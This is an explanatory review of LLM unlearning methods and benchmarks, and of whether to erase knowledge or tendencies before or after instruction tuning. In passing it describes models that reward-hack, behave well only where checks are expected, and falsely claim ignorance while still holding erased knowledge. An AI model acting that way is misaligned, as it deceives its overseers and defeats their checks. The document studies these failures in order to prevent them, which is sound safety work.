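# Unlearning before or after instruction tuning, and what carries over from the base model

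## Base models, instruction tuning and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, such as a private person's details or practical knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in stages. They first train a model to predict text, which yields a base model, and then tune it to respond to requests, which yields an assistant. They can erase the unwanted material between those two steps or after both, or try to keep it out of the training text to begin with. They face the same choice of timing with unwanted tendencies, such as a disposition to deceive, but the evidence there looks rather different.

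### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage, uses most of the training text. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it. Most of this text comes from the web. For example, Dolma, an openly released pretraining corpus that Barolo (2026) describes in *From Tokens to Agents*, has three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model learns nearly everything it can later recite about chemistry, or about a minor novelist, during pretraining.

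Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which keeps the pretraining task but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text, typically heavy on mathematics, code and long documents. There is no agreed boundary between midtraining and late pretraining, and the mix often includes questions with worked answers, so a current base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before instruction tuning.

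Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token task but changes the data to requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, needed only about 13,000 of these pairs, according to Barolo, while modern systems often use millions, some of them synthetic. The training updates all of the model's parameters, so unlearning done before instruction tuning has a problem: the later training can change the weights it set.

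Base models and instruction-tuned models respond differently to questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Canada? What is the capital of Peru?", since lines like that often appear together in quizzes. An instruction-tuned model will reply that the capital is Canberra. These replies are invented, but the pattern is typical. When Barolo ran one prompt through the base and tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, the base version continued the text and the tuned version answered it. The base model still holds the fact, and will probably produce "Canberra" if prompted with "The capital of Australia is". A base model's rambling reply to a question is therefore weak evidence about what its weights contain.

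Preference training follows instruction tuning. In this stage, people (or other models) compare several answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers then run further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct answers. The term "post-training" covers everything from instruction tuning onward.

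### What an unlearning method optimises

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two bodies of data. The forget set holds the data whose effect the developer wants gone, and the retain set holds data on which performance has to stay up. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, call this exact unlearning. For a large model it costs far too much, so nearly all published methods are approximate: they fine-tune the existing weights for a short while on a purpose-built loss. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, gives the usual form as a forget loss plus a retain loss. With a weight λ to set the balance between them, as many methods have, it reads

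$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(D_F;\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(D_R;\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and D with a subscript for the forget set or the retain set. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set or a penalty on drifting away from the original model's predictions there. Most of the invention goes into the forget loss.

The simplest choice is gradient ascent. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set and minimises

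$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

so that each step makes the forget text less likely. The trouble is that the logarithm of a probability has no floor. However thoroughly the model has lost the text, the loss can always go lower, and the cheapest way down is soon to wreck the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: usefulness drops quickly to zero and the output turns to gibberish. They show in a toy classifier that the gradient keeps roughly the same size even on examples the model has already unlearned, so nothing slows the process down.

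Adding the ordinary loss on the retain set gives gradient difference, one of the baselines that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried in *TOFU*, a benchmark about invented authors:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the retain term on BBC news articles, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Gradient ascent alone lowered the score on the forget set from 63.9 to 0, but it also lowered the score on the retain set from 55.2 to 0. With the retain term added, the forget score was 31.0, close to the 33.1 of a model that had never trained on those articles. The retain score still fell to 27.3, about half its original value.

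Negative preference optimisation (NPO) attacks the missing floor. It starts from the DPO loss,

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

in which the subscripts w and l mark the preferred and the rejected answer, "ref" marks a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function (it squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and β is a setting that governs how strongly the loss reacts to a change from that copy. A forget set supplies only answers to reject. So Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred term and, with a change of constant, arrive at

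$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where r is the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the forget text becomes less likely than it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, the weight on a passage of 100 tokens is down to about 0.2 once each token has lost a fifth of its probability. As β itself goes to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

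Zhang and colleagues report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when the forget set made up half of the data. This did not carry over cleanly to real news text. In a test by Lee and colleagues, NPO without a retain term drove both the forget and retain scores to 0. With a retain term, the retain score fell from 55.2 to 40.5, but the forget score was still 54.6, so the model could still answer most of what it was supposed to forget.

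Another family of methods trains the weights so that the model's internal activations on forget text move away from their usual values while those on retain text stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, CUT, the forerunner of RMU, which later work uses as a standard baseline. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that borders on hazardous in biology, computer security and chemistry. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only 1.5 points.

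### Suppression, removal, and facts against tendencies

A fall like that may mean that the information has gone from the weights (removal), or that the model still holds it but no longer outputs it (suppression). Some methods encourage suppression. One of the TOFU baselines trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer", and Maini and colleagues point out that once a model abstains like this, it is hard to tell whether it still holds the facts. Quite shallow changes can bring back supposedly lost material. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common software framework for the field, cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the question raised the scores of "unlearned" models by as much as tenfold.

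Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick the right answer to WMDP questions. It did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also attacked a larger model with an automated search for prompts that force an answer. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They conclude from the probes that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. That conclusion seems premature, because a linear probe detects only information that the activations hold in a simple form, the attack used one question from each of two subjects, and neither test changed the weights.

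The distinction between suppression and removal was made for knowledge and is harder to apply to a tendency. Maini and colleagues exclude "behavior level" unlearning from their benchmark because they consider alignment a separate field. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) do count biases and capabilities among the possible targets in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers. They say that researchers usually handle a broad target by collecting related samples and using them as the forget set.

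A forget set makes sense for a fact, since the samples contain the fact to be erased. It is less clear what the forget set should contain for a tendency such as deception, which is a matter of what the model does with what it knows. Novels, court reports and histories of espionage all describe deceit, but a model needs much the same material to recognise a lie as to tell one.

Dispositions such as honesty are harder still to measure in a base model. It will continue a swindler's letter deceitfully and a sworn statement soberly, because such texts usually continue that way, so it is not obvious whose disposition a test would measure. Only after instruction tuning does the model respond as a fairly consistent speaker. A multiple-choice virology test, by contrast, works reasonably well on either kind of model if the format is suitable.

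### The relearning test

The most direct way to tell whether unlearning removed information or only suppressed it is the relearning test, which trains the unlearned model further and measures how quickly and fully its old performance returns. If the information is gone from the weights, the model should relearn it at the same pace as a model that never had it, so a faster or fuller recovery suggests that the information was only suppressed.

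How to interpret the result depends heavily on what the extra training contains. Dorna and colleagues separate interventions that show the model the forget set again from those that do not, such as further training on unrelated text. Any model learns something from seeing the forget set, so tests that show it again need a control model that was trained without the forget data and then given the same relearning. Unrelated text contains nothing to relearn from, so if the old answers return after training on it, that suggests unlearning had only suppressed them. The tester still has to rule out that the model has only become better at taking tests.

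The recovery fraction puts a number on the return:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after later training} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

Suppose a model answers 65% of the questions on some topic correctly, 30% after unlearning, and 44% after further training. Then R = (44 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 14/35 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the lost performance came back. R is 0 if none of it returns and 1 if all of it does. If a control model that never saw the material also starts at 30% and reaches 37% after the same training, half of the 14-point gain is ordinary learning, and R alone would overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. R is also unstable when unlearning barely lowers the score, because the denominator is close to zero.

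A low R applies only to the training the tester tried. A longer run or better-chosen data might have brought more back.

### Two orders of work, and where the benchmarks start

In the erase-then-tune order, the developer unlearns in the base model, then applies instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Like a long relearning test, this later training could bring back the erased knowledge. Most of the data is unrelated to the erased topic, but some of the millions of examples may well touch on it. In the tune-then-erase order, the developer finishes the assistant and unlearns at the end. The developer can then test the same model it releases, but unlearning can damage what post-training added. Li and colleagues have this order in mind when they propose that providers of closed models remove hazardous knowledge before serving a model to users. If the weights are public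 or customers can fine-tune the model, a late erasure must also withstand further training.

The terms used in the literature tend to obscure whether unlearning happens before or after instruction tuning. The survey by Qiu and colleagues sorts methods into training-time, post-training and inference-time unlearning, but "post-training" covers any change to a trained model's weights, whether or not the model has been tuned to follow instructions. The three most widely used benchmarks, all from 2024, don't settle the choice either, because they start from different kinds of model.

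WMDP tests unlearning after instruction tuning. Li and colleagues used two chat models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Yi-34B-Chat, and tried to remove hazardous knowledge the models already held, without first teaching them anything new. Later work has largely used the same models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, applies unlearning directly to Zephyr-7B, as well as to the small Phi-1.5. It describes both as pre-trained, which is only loosely true of Zephyr-7B because that model had also been instruction-tuned.

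MUSE starts from base models, uses no instruction tuning, and tests the unlearning of material learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. To make sure the material was new to the models, Lee and colleagues chose LLaMA-2 7B for news, because it was released before the articles they used, and ICLM-7B for books, because its pretraining data exclude Harry Potter. They fine-tuned each model on the forget and retain sets together, then applied unlearning methods to remove the forget set's influence. An advantage of this design is that a second copy, fine-tuned on the retain set alone, shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

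TOFU is harder to classify as a test of base or instruction-tuned models. It has 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Maini and colleagues say they used Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 "base models", which they first fine-tuned on the whole set for five epochs. But *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) identifies the fine-tuned Llama model released with TOFU as Llama2-chat-7B, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. Even if the original weights came from a true base model, the model has been trained on questions and answers before unlearning begins, so it is neither a plain base model nor a finished assistant. This matters because TOFU has been so influential. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

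Another limitation of TOFU and MUSE is that the material to forget is added last, in a short fine-tuning run on a small set of texts. A real base model learns hazardous biology from documents scattered across pretraining, and there is no particular reason to expect that knowledge to be as easy to remove, or to stay removed. None of the three benchmarks includes instruction tuning after unlearning in its standard procedure, so none tests what happens when unlearning comes first.

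Whether to unlearn before or after instruction tuning therefore depends on two questions that the standard scores don't settle. The first is whether unlearning done in the base model survives later training. The second is whether the facts and tendencies a base model has learned still shape its behavior after instruction tuning. Erasing a bad tendency beforehand achieves little if post-training overwrites it anyway, but may help a great deal if post-training only hides it.

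## The case for erasing before instruction tuning

Some people argue for unlearning in the base model because they worry about the model's tendencies, and others because they worry about what it knows. The arguments about tendencies depend on how reinforcement learning works, while those about knowledge depend mostly on cost. Nearly all of them assume that the erasure lasts through later training.

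### Reinforcement learning needs something to reinforce

Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) argue in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* that developers should eradicate unwanted tendencies before reinforcement learning starts. These include deceptiveness, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), cruelty, spite and extortion. They regard reinforcement learning as the main current source of misalignment, but they say it can only strengthen tendencies a model already has. If a model never attempts a hack, for example, it never earns a reward for hacking, so training can't make hacking more common. They expect tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general ability, and they say some may still appear during reinforcement learning.

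The premise follows from how the training works. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes N attempts at the same problem. In its simplest version, each attempt i gets an advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

where r is the reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If none of the attempts contains a hack, no reward can reach hacking directly.

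Sondej and colleagues' argument supports erasing the tendency before reinforcement learning, but not necessarily before instruction tuning. A developer could tune the base model on good answers, erase the tendency from the resulting assistant, and only then begin reinforcement learning. That order would satisfy their argument just as well, and the tendency would be easier to measure by then. The argument favours erasing from the base model only if instruction tuning, like reinforcement learning, would strengthen the tendency.

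The premise has decent evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from work on reasoning ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. In one, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when k was small, but the base models often caught up when k was large, so they could already produce the successful answers. In the other, Zhao and colleagues controlled the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning tended to concentrate a model's output on patterns it had learned from that data.

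Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than this. In *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by its base model, though the base model might have caught up with hundreds. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested up to 512 attempts. When a model already had the component skills, reinforcement learning taught it combinations that the version before this training did not reach even in 512 attempts. When it lacked those skills, the earlier version caught up by about 32 attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes new behaviour to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information, rather than to reinforcement learning alone, but agents in training often have all of these.

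Deception may be hard to erase permanently because it draws on skills that a developer wants to keep, such as working out what another person believes and choosing what to mention. If reinforcement learning can assemble new skills from old components, it might assemble deception from these skills, even in a model that had lost every example of it. None of these experiments tested that, so it remains a guess.

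### How rare is rare enough?

In the closest test of the premise, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on nine million text puzzles, so they controlled everything the models learned from. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. Even when the lock hasn't changed, the key fails by chance one time in five. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the hammer is more likely to work than the key after two failures. The experimenters varied how often the training puzzles showed a switch to the hammer at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions made after two failures down to 1 in 23,000.

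When the base model gave the hammer a probability of 1 in 23, reinforcement learning taught the model to switch in 21 of 30 runs. When the probability was 1 in 232 or lower, it did so in none of 90 runs. Instead, it reduced the hammer's probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key. Sondej and colleagues would hope for this result, since a behaviour that started out rare enough became even rarer.

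However, when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave models at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts would contain at least one success with the new action. If each attempt has the same chance q of such a success, and training uses G groups of N attempts, the expected number of these groups is

$$E = G\left[1 - (1-q)^N\right]$$

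In the puzzles, about half of the runs learned the switch when E was around 35. If unlearning leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance that an attempt contains a rewarded hack, and each group has 16 attempts, about 0.16% of groups will contain one. E then reaches 35 after about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. If the hack is ten times rarer, that rises to about 3.5 million attempts. The threshold of 35 comes from these puzzles and from models of at most 85 million parameters, so the numbers don't carry over to a real assistant. But incomplete erasure probably still delays a behaviour's return in proportion to how rare it makes the behaviour, and nearly all practical unlearning methods are approximate.

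Most of the successful runs also learned to switch tools as a general habit, on all nine of the test puzzles' rules at once. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never tried the alternative. By analogy, a model rewarded for cheating on one kind of task might start cheating on others where the developer had successfully erased the tendency. The developer would then have to erase it in every setting where a reward might revive it.

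### MUDMAN, a method for erasing without collateral damage

Sondej's group has also built an unlearning method with this use in mind. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, report that almost every technique they tried raised the loss on the forget set, and that relearning typically restored it at once. They suspected that careless damage was part of the problem. Most methods disturb many weights and then train on the retain set to repair what they broke. MUDMAN tries to avoid breaking it. For each weight it compares the unlearning gradient $g_u$ with the retaining gradient $g_r$, and it uses the update only if the two agree in sign:

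$$\text{update} \propto m\, g_u, \qquad m = 1 \text{ when } g_u g_r > 0, \text{ else } m = 0$$

The product of the two gradients is positive exactly when they have the same sign, so m turns the update on or off for each weight.

Sondej and colleagues update only the weights whose unlearning and retaining gradients have the same sign, a rule they call disruption masking. The signs agree for roughly half of the weights. For these weights, a small step that makes the model worse on the forget set also makes it slightly better on the retain set. The retaining sign comes from a running average over many batches, so that no single batch determines it.

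MUDMAN combines this rule with meta-learning. It periodically copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set to bring back the unwanted ability, and computes the unlearning gradient on the copy. Sondej and colleagues think this helps because ordinary unlearning soon makes a harmful circuit dormant, after which gradients can't be used to locate it. Training the copy reactivates the circuit so unlearning can continue. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradients to a constant size, since they shrink late in the process.

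Their main claim is that MUDMAN outperforms TAR, an earlier meta-learning method by Tamirisa and colleagues, by 40%. That figure is a comparison of the two methods after relearning, not the share of target knowledge that MUDMAN removes. They also compared it with a version of TAR that they had simplified to fit their set-up, leaving out the initial step of adding noise to the model's internal representations. The models were small, with 14 million, 135 million and about a billion parameters, and the targets were Python programming and biology text. After unlearning, they retrained each model directly on the forget set. They did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the 40% doesn't directly support the argument about tendencies.

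An appendix does test unlearning on a tendency, cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse as the forget set and harmless answers as the retain set. Sondej and colleagues report "partial success". Disruption masking helped somewhat, but meta-learning didn't help at all, which they found puzzling and took as a hint that cruel tendencies may be shallower than skills or knowledge. The test may instead measure how readily a model produces a certain kind of text. A model can lose the ability to recite ways of hurting an animal and still treat people callously when a task rewards it.

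### Refusals that later training can break

In a comment under the progress report, a critic asked why anyone would need unlearning for this. The critic argued that if the aim is a model so nice that it never explores bad behaviour, that concerns how the model behaves, not what its weights contain, so ordinary refusal training should be enough. The critic is apparently Fabien Roger, since Sondej refers in a reply to "your paper with Aghyad Deeb", and Roger co-wrote Deeb's 2024 paper on whether unlearning removes information from weights.

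Sondej agreed that robust suppression would be enough, but he thinks further changes to a model are likely to disrupt its refusals. He would feel safer with the bad material out of the weights, especially if removing it takes little extra effort. The MUDMAN paper cites evidence for this worry. Andrew Lee and colleagues found that preference training makes small changes that hide unwanted abilities without removing them, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to.

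The case for erasing early assumes that unlearning actually removes the material. Roger had argued for such removal in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). But when he and Deeb retrained unlearned models on some of the erased facts, the models recovered many of the others. For facts from pretraining, no method they tried came close to halving accuracy on those other facts after retraining. Roger concluded that the unlearning methods of the time were much closer to refusal training than to removal. If erasing early only suppresses the material, later training can disrupt that suppression in the same way.

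The case for erasing before instruction tuning is clearest when the developer also publishes the base model. A plain base model has had no refusal training, so nothing else in it would stop it from producing the material. Preferring removal to refusal is not enough reason to erase early, because removing the material from the finished assistant would also avoid relying on refusals.

### Why not just penalise the behaviour?

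Roger pressed hardest on what a developer would erase. He argued that if the developer can recognise bad behaviour in the kinds of cases that come up in training, it can simply give that behaviour a negative reward. Sondej replied that simple unlearning is much the same, because gradient ascent on a text and a penalty on it both lower its log-probability. Any way of making unlearning more selective should therefore do the same for penalties. He was willing to drop the word "unlearning" if it misled people.

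Unlearning could, however, have an advantage over reinforcement learning when the behaviour is rare. Reinforcement learning penalises only what the model produces during training, while a forget set can include behaviour that the model shows once in a million attempts. A developer worried about a rare but serious tendency could work on it without waiting for it to appear. The developer would need realistic examples, and unlearning them would have to change the model's own behaviour as well as its ability to continue that sort of text.

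If the developer can't recognise the behaviour reliably, it has to work with the cases it can check and hope the effect spreads to the rest. Roger bets it wouldn't. He thinks the model may learn to behave well where checking is easy and badly where checking is hard, and he doubts that unlearning on the easy cases would prevent this better than ordinary reinforcement learning with heavy penalties. He would rather see developers spend their time finding bad behaviour and building training tasks where it is easy to notice. Large gains in further experiments could change his mind.

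Sondej conceded much of this. He admitted that unlearning the easy-to-check behaviour while reinforcement learning accidentally rewards the sneaky kind could produce exactly the policy that Roger describes. That is a reason to unlearn first, and Sondej hopes to remove the bad behaviour before reinforcement learning starts, so that the model explores it less. His plan depends on the easy cases generalising to the sneaky ones, and he wrote that he was "very unsure" about this.

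Roger's last comment in the exchange compares three times at which a developer could train against behaviour that is easy to notice:

| When | What the developer hopes for | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | The model doesn't explore bad behaviour | Unrelated training erodes the effect; the model may still behave well only where it expects checks |
| During it | The same, with no chance for the effect to erode | The model learns to behave well only where it expects checks |
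| After it | The effect spreads to subtle bad behaviour | It spreads in some unintended way, or not at all |

He considers all three "fine-ish" and is unsure whether unlearning would improve the early option. He thinks training during reinforcement learning makes the most sense if the worry is damage to the model's abilities. (Concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks chosen concepts inside a model while it trains, also acts during training rather than before it.) Sondej suspects that erosion happens because the bad behaviour is only disabled, and that a real removal would be very unlikely to come undone by chance. At the time he had tested his models only against deliberate attacks, not against training on unrelated data.

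He also reported an early result on removing a tendency to make threats. The selective technique damaged the model's general text prediction less than the baseline did. Deliberate fine-tuning still brought the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly.

The exchange leaves the central question open. Roger had asked what information unlearning would remove in the case of "evilness", and what the forget set would be. Sondej wasn't sure he understood the point, and replied that making a model unable to relearn bad behaviour was probably too much to ask. He would settle for resistance to low-effort attacks. But large-scale reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, and it may search for a rewarded behaviour far longer than any tester would. Sondej liked the idea of testing models in an environment with both easy-to-check and hard-to-check misbehaviour, but he considered it outside his project.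 Without such an experiment, the mechanism behind the argument is plausible but undemonstrated.

### Knowledge that is too expensive to retrain away

For knowledge, a simpler argument is that pretraining is too expensive to repeat, so unlearning is most needed for what a model learned during it. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, point out that most earlier work erased material from fine-tuned models. They consider this less critical because a developer can often repeat the fine-tuning without the offending data.

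They tested this on Yi-6B, a base model with six billion parameters. Since they couldn't retrain it, they estimated how a retrained model would perform by running the original on unseen documents of the same kind. Yi-6B predicted text from 100 books in its training data with 55.3% accuracy and text from unseen books with 50.7%, so they aimed for 50.7%. Gradient ascent alone lowered the accuracy to 52.5%. Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on similar text lowered it to 50.1%, and the MMLU score fell only from 63.4% to 63.1%. For 500 scientific papers there was almost nothing to erase by this measure, because the model predicted seen and unseen papers equally well. All these scores were measured right after unlearning, so they don't show whether the erasure would have lasted.

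Roger and Deeb's experiments also suggest that facts learned in pretraining are harder to unlearn. Unlearning seemed to work on random birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, but it failed on all three of their datasets of facts from pretraining. Roger warns that the birthday result comes from a single dataset, and a commenter suggested that random birthdays may be easy to erase because nothing else the model knows depends on them. Still, if the difference is real, tests on newly taught facts, such as facts about TOFU's invented authors, make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

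The assumption that fine-tuning is easy to repeat was more reasonable in 2024. A developer that now runs post-training on millions of examples, followed by long reinforcement learning, will be less willing to start over. Even if Yao and colleagues are right about what most needs erasing, that doesn't settle when to erase it. The chat models in WMDP had learned their hazardous biology in pretraining, and CUT lowered their scores on it after they had been tuned. The cost argument does give developers a fallback. A developer that finds a problem in a finished assistant can return to the base model, erase the material there and tune again, if it can pay for the second round.

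### One base model for many assistants

The next argument is an inference from how companies build products, not a research finding. A developer may turn one base model into a chatbot, a coding agent and a dozen specialised versions, and if the weights are public, outside developers will make hundreds more. Erasing hazardous knowledge once from the base model would cover all of these versions, whereas erasing it after instruction tuning means repeating the work for each one, and nobody can make outside developers do that.

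For this to work, the erasure has to survive all of those tunings, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The developer would save work on unlearning but would still have to test each version it releases. All the versions also have to be better off without the same material, and a model for vaccine researchers may need some of the virology that a public chatbot should lack. Roger comes close to a solution when he suggests using information removal to produce model variants with or without particular knowledge. For filtered pretraining data, he describes the reverse order, in which a developer trains a minimal base model without the specialised knowledge and then adds ability in chosen domains. A developer could likewise start from an erased base model and add the virology back only to the versions that need it.

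### Tuning that repairs the damage

The last reason to erase early, which again rests on reasoning and not on any experiment, is that unlearning tends to harm general ability. Instruction tuning and the later stages can repair some of that harm if the developer erases before them. If the developer erases last, the released model keeps the harm unless it gets another round of training.

Sondej and colleagues are pessimistic about such repairs. In their progress report, they argue that pretraining has already used an enormous amount of computing to optimise the weights, so restoring damaged weights also takes a great deal of computing and will probably miss some of the damage. Post-training is long compared with unlearning experiments but short compared with pretraining, so it may well restore fluency and the ability to follow instructions but leave gaps in the model's knowledge of subjects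 that the tuning data barely mentions.

A worse problem is that repair can also undo the erasure. When Sondej and colleagues unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Much of the apparent forgetting seems to have come from damage to something the two facts share, possibly the model's grasp of the word "capital". Anything that repairs this shared part will help the model recall both facts. The same could happen with biology. If a model fails hazardous questions because unlearning has damaged its ordinary biology knowledge, then harmless biology questions in the tuning data may restore both that knowledge and the hazardous answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers this explanation for the return of supposedly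 erased facts.

The more a developer relies on later tuning to repair the model, the more it risks restoring the erased knowledge. A more selective method would lower that risk by doing less damage, but then the chance to repair damage would be little reason to erase early.

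## The case for erasing after instruction tuning

The simplest argument for erasing last is that no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning follows that could bring the erased material back. It also helps that the model is by then an assistant, which answers questions and can say that it doesn't know something.

### Working on the model that people use

Users talk to the tuned model, so an erasure has to change that model's behaviour. A developer who erases after instruction tuning can test the finished assistant on questions users are likely to ask, unlearn, test it again, and release the exact weights they tested. If they erase before tuning, they have to predict how the model will behave after several more stages of training.

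Some unwanted material isn't in the base model. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model may memorise sensitive information while someone adapts it to a particular task. If a bank tunes an assistant on customer letters, for example, nothing done earlier to the base model can remove those customers' details.

Unwanted behaviour can also appear at any stage of training, as He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. One of their examples is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Sondej's group would reply that reinforcement learning only strengthens what is already there, so an earlier erasure could have prevented the cheating. They may be right, but the developer would have had to guess in advance which behaviours to erase, whereas with late erasure it only has to notice them.

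The promise that no training will follow the erasure covers only the developer's own plans. Released models, especially those with public weights, are often fine-tuned further, as He, Jiang and colleagues also note. Companies with closed models keep updating them too. If the next round of post-training starts from the unlearned weights, the erasure has to survive that training, just as one done before instruction tuning would.

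Erasing after instruction tuning also puts the assistant's skills at risk, since no later stage repairs them. *RapidUn* (2025) reports that unlearning could lower the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The drop was clearest on the strict measure that requires an answer to satisfy every instruction in the prompt.

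### Teaching a model to say that it doesn't know

A model that has lost a fact still has to respond when a user asks about it. After gradient ascent it tends to produce repeated symbols, and after RMU it often invents an answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it should instead treat the question like one about something it never saw, and say that it doesn't know in a reply that fits the question. Instruction-tuned models have usually learned to do this already.

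Li, Wang and colleagues therefore treat unlearning as a kind of knowledge editing. Editing methods change a stored fact, for example by replacing the name of a former president with that of the current one. For unlearning, they replace the fact with an admission of ignorance. Stock phrases such as "I don't have an answer to that" worked rather poorly as replacements, so they had the model write its own refusal for each question, using instructions and a few examples. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a Llama-2 chat model edited this way apologised that it couldn't provide information on that book. With the stock phrases, the same editing method had produced the answer "204 years ago."

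Twenty people rated the answers on a five-point scale. For WISE, one of the two best editing methods, the self-written refusals raised the score for fitting the question by 0.39 and lowered the score for trustworthiness by 0.23. WISE still had the highest trustworthiness score. But it keeps its edits in a side memory, so a well-phrased refusal may be weak evidence that the original weights no longer contain the fact.

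Erasing after instruction tuning has a real advantage because a plain base model can't easily write its own refusals on request. The advantage isn't absolute, however. *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes a base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, refusing to write a misleading product review. This is a single case, and refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance, but it suggests that instruction tuning strengthens a tendency to refuse that some base models already have.

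The more serious worry is that the admission of ignorance may be false. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B with WMDP's biology questions. Models trained to reply "I don't know" often did so in conversation, but they still picked many of the right answers when the same questions were multiple choice, which showed that they had learned to hide the knowledge. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns of the same failure in models that handle images.

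Gu and colleagues also asked each refused question a second time, with a mild follow-up. They report the share of questions that the model refused in both rounds:

$$\text{RR2R} = \text{RR} \times \frac{\text{questions refused in both rounds}}{\text{questions refused in the first round}}$$

where RR is the share refused in the first round. After RMU alone, the model refused only 1.4% of the questions. Training it to say "I don't know" on top of RMU raised that to 63.4%, but only 26.2% held through the second round. Nearly three in five refusals gave way when the user simply asked again.

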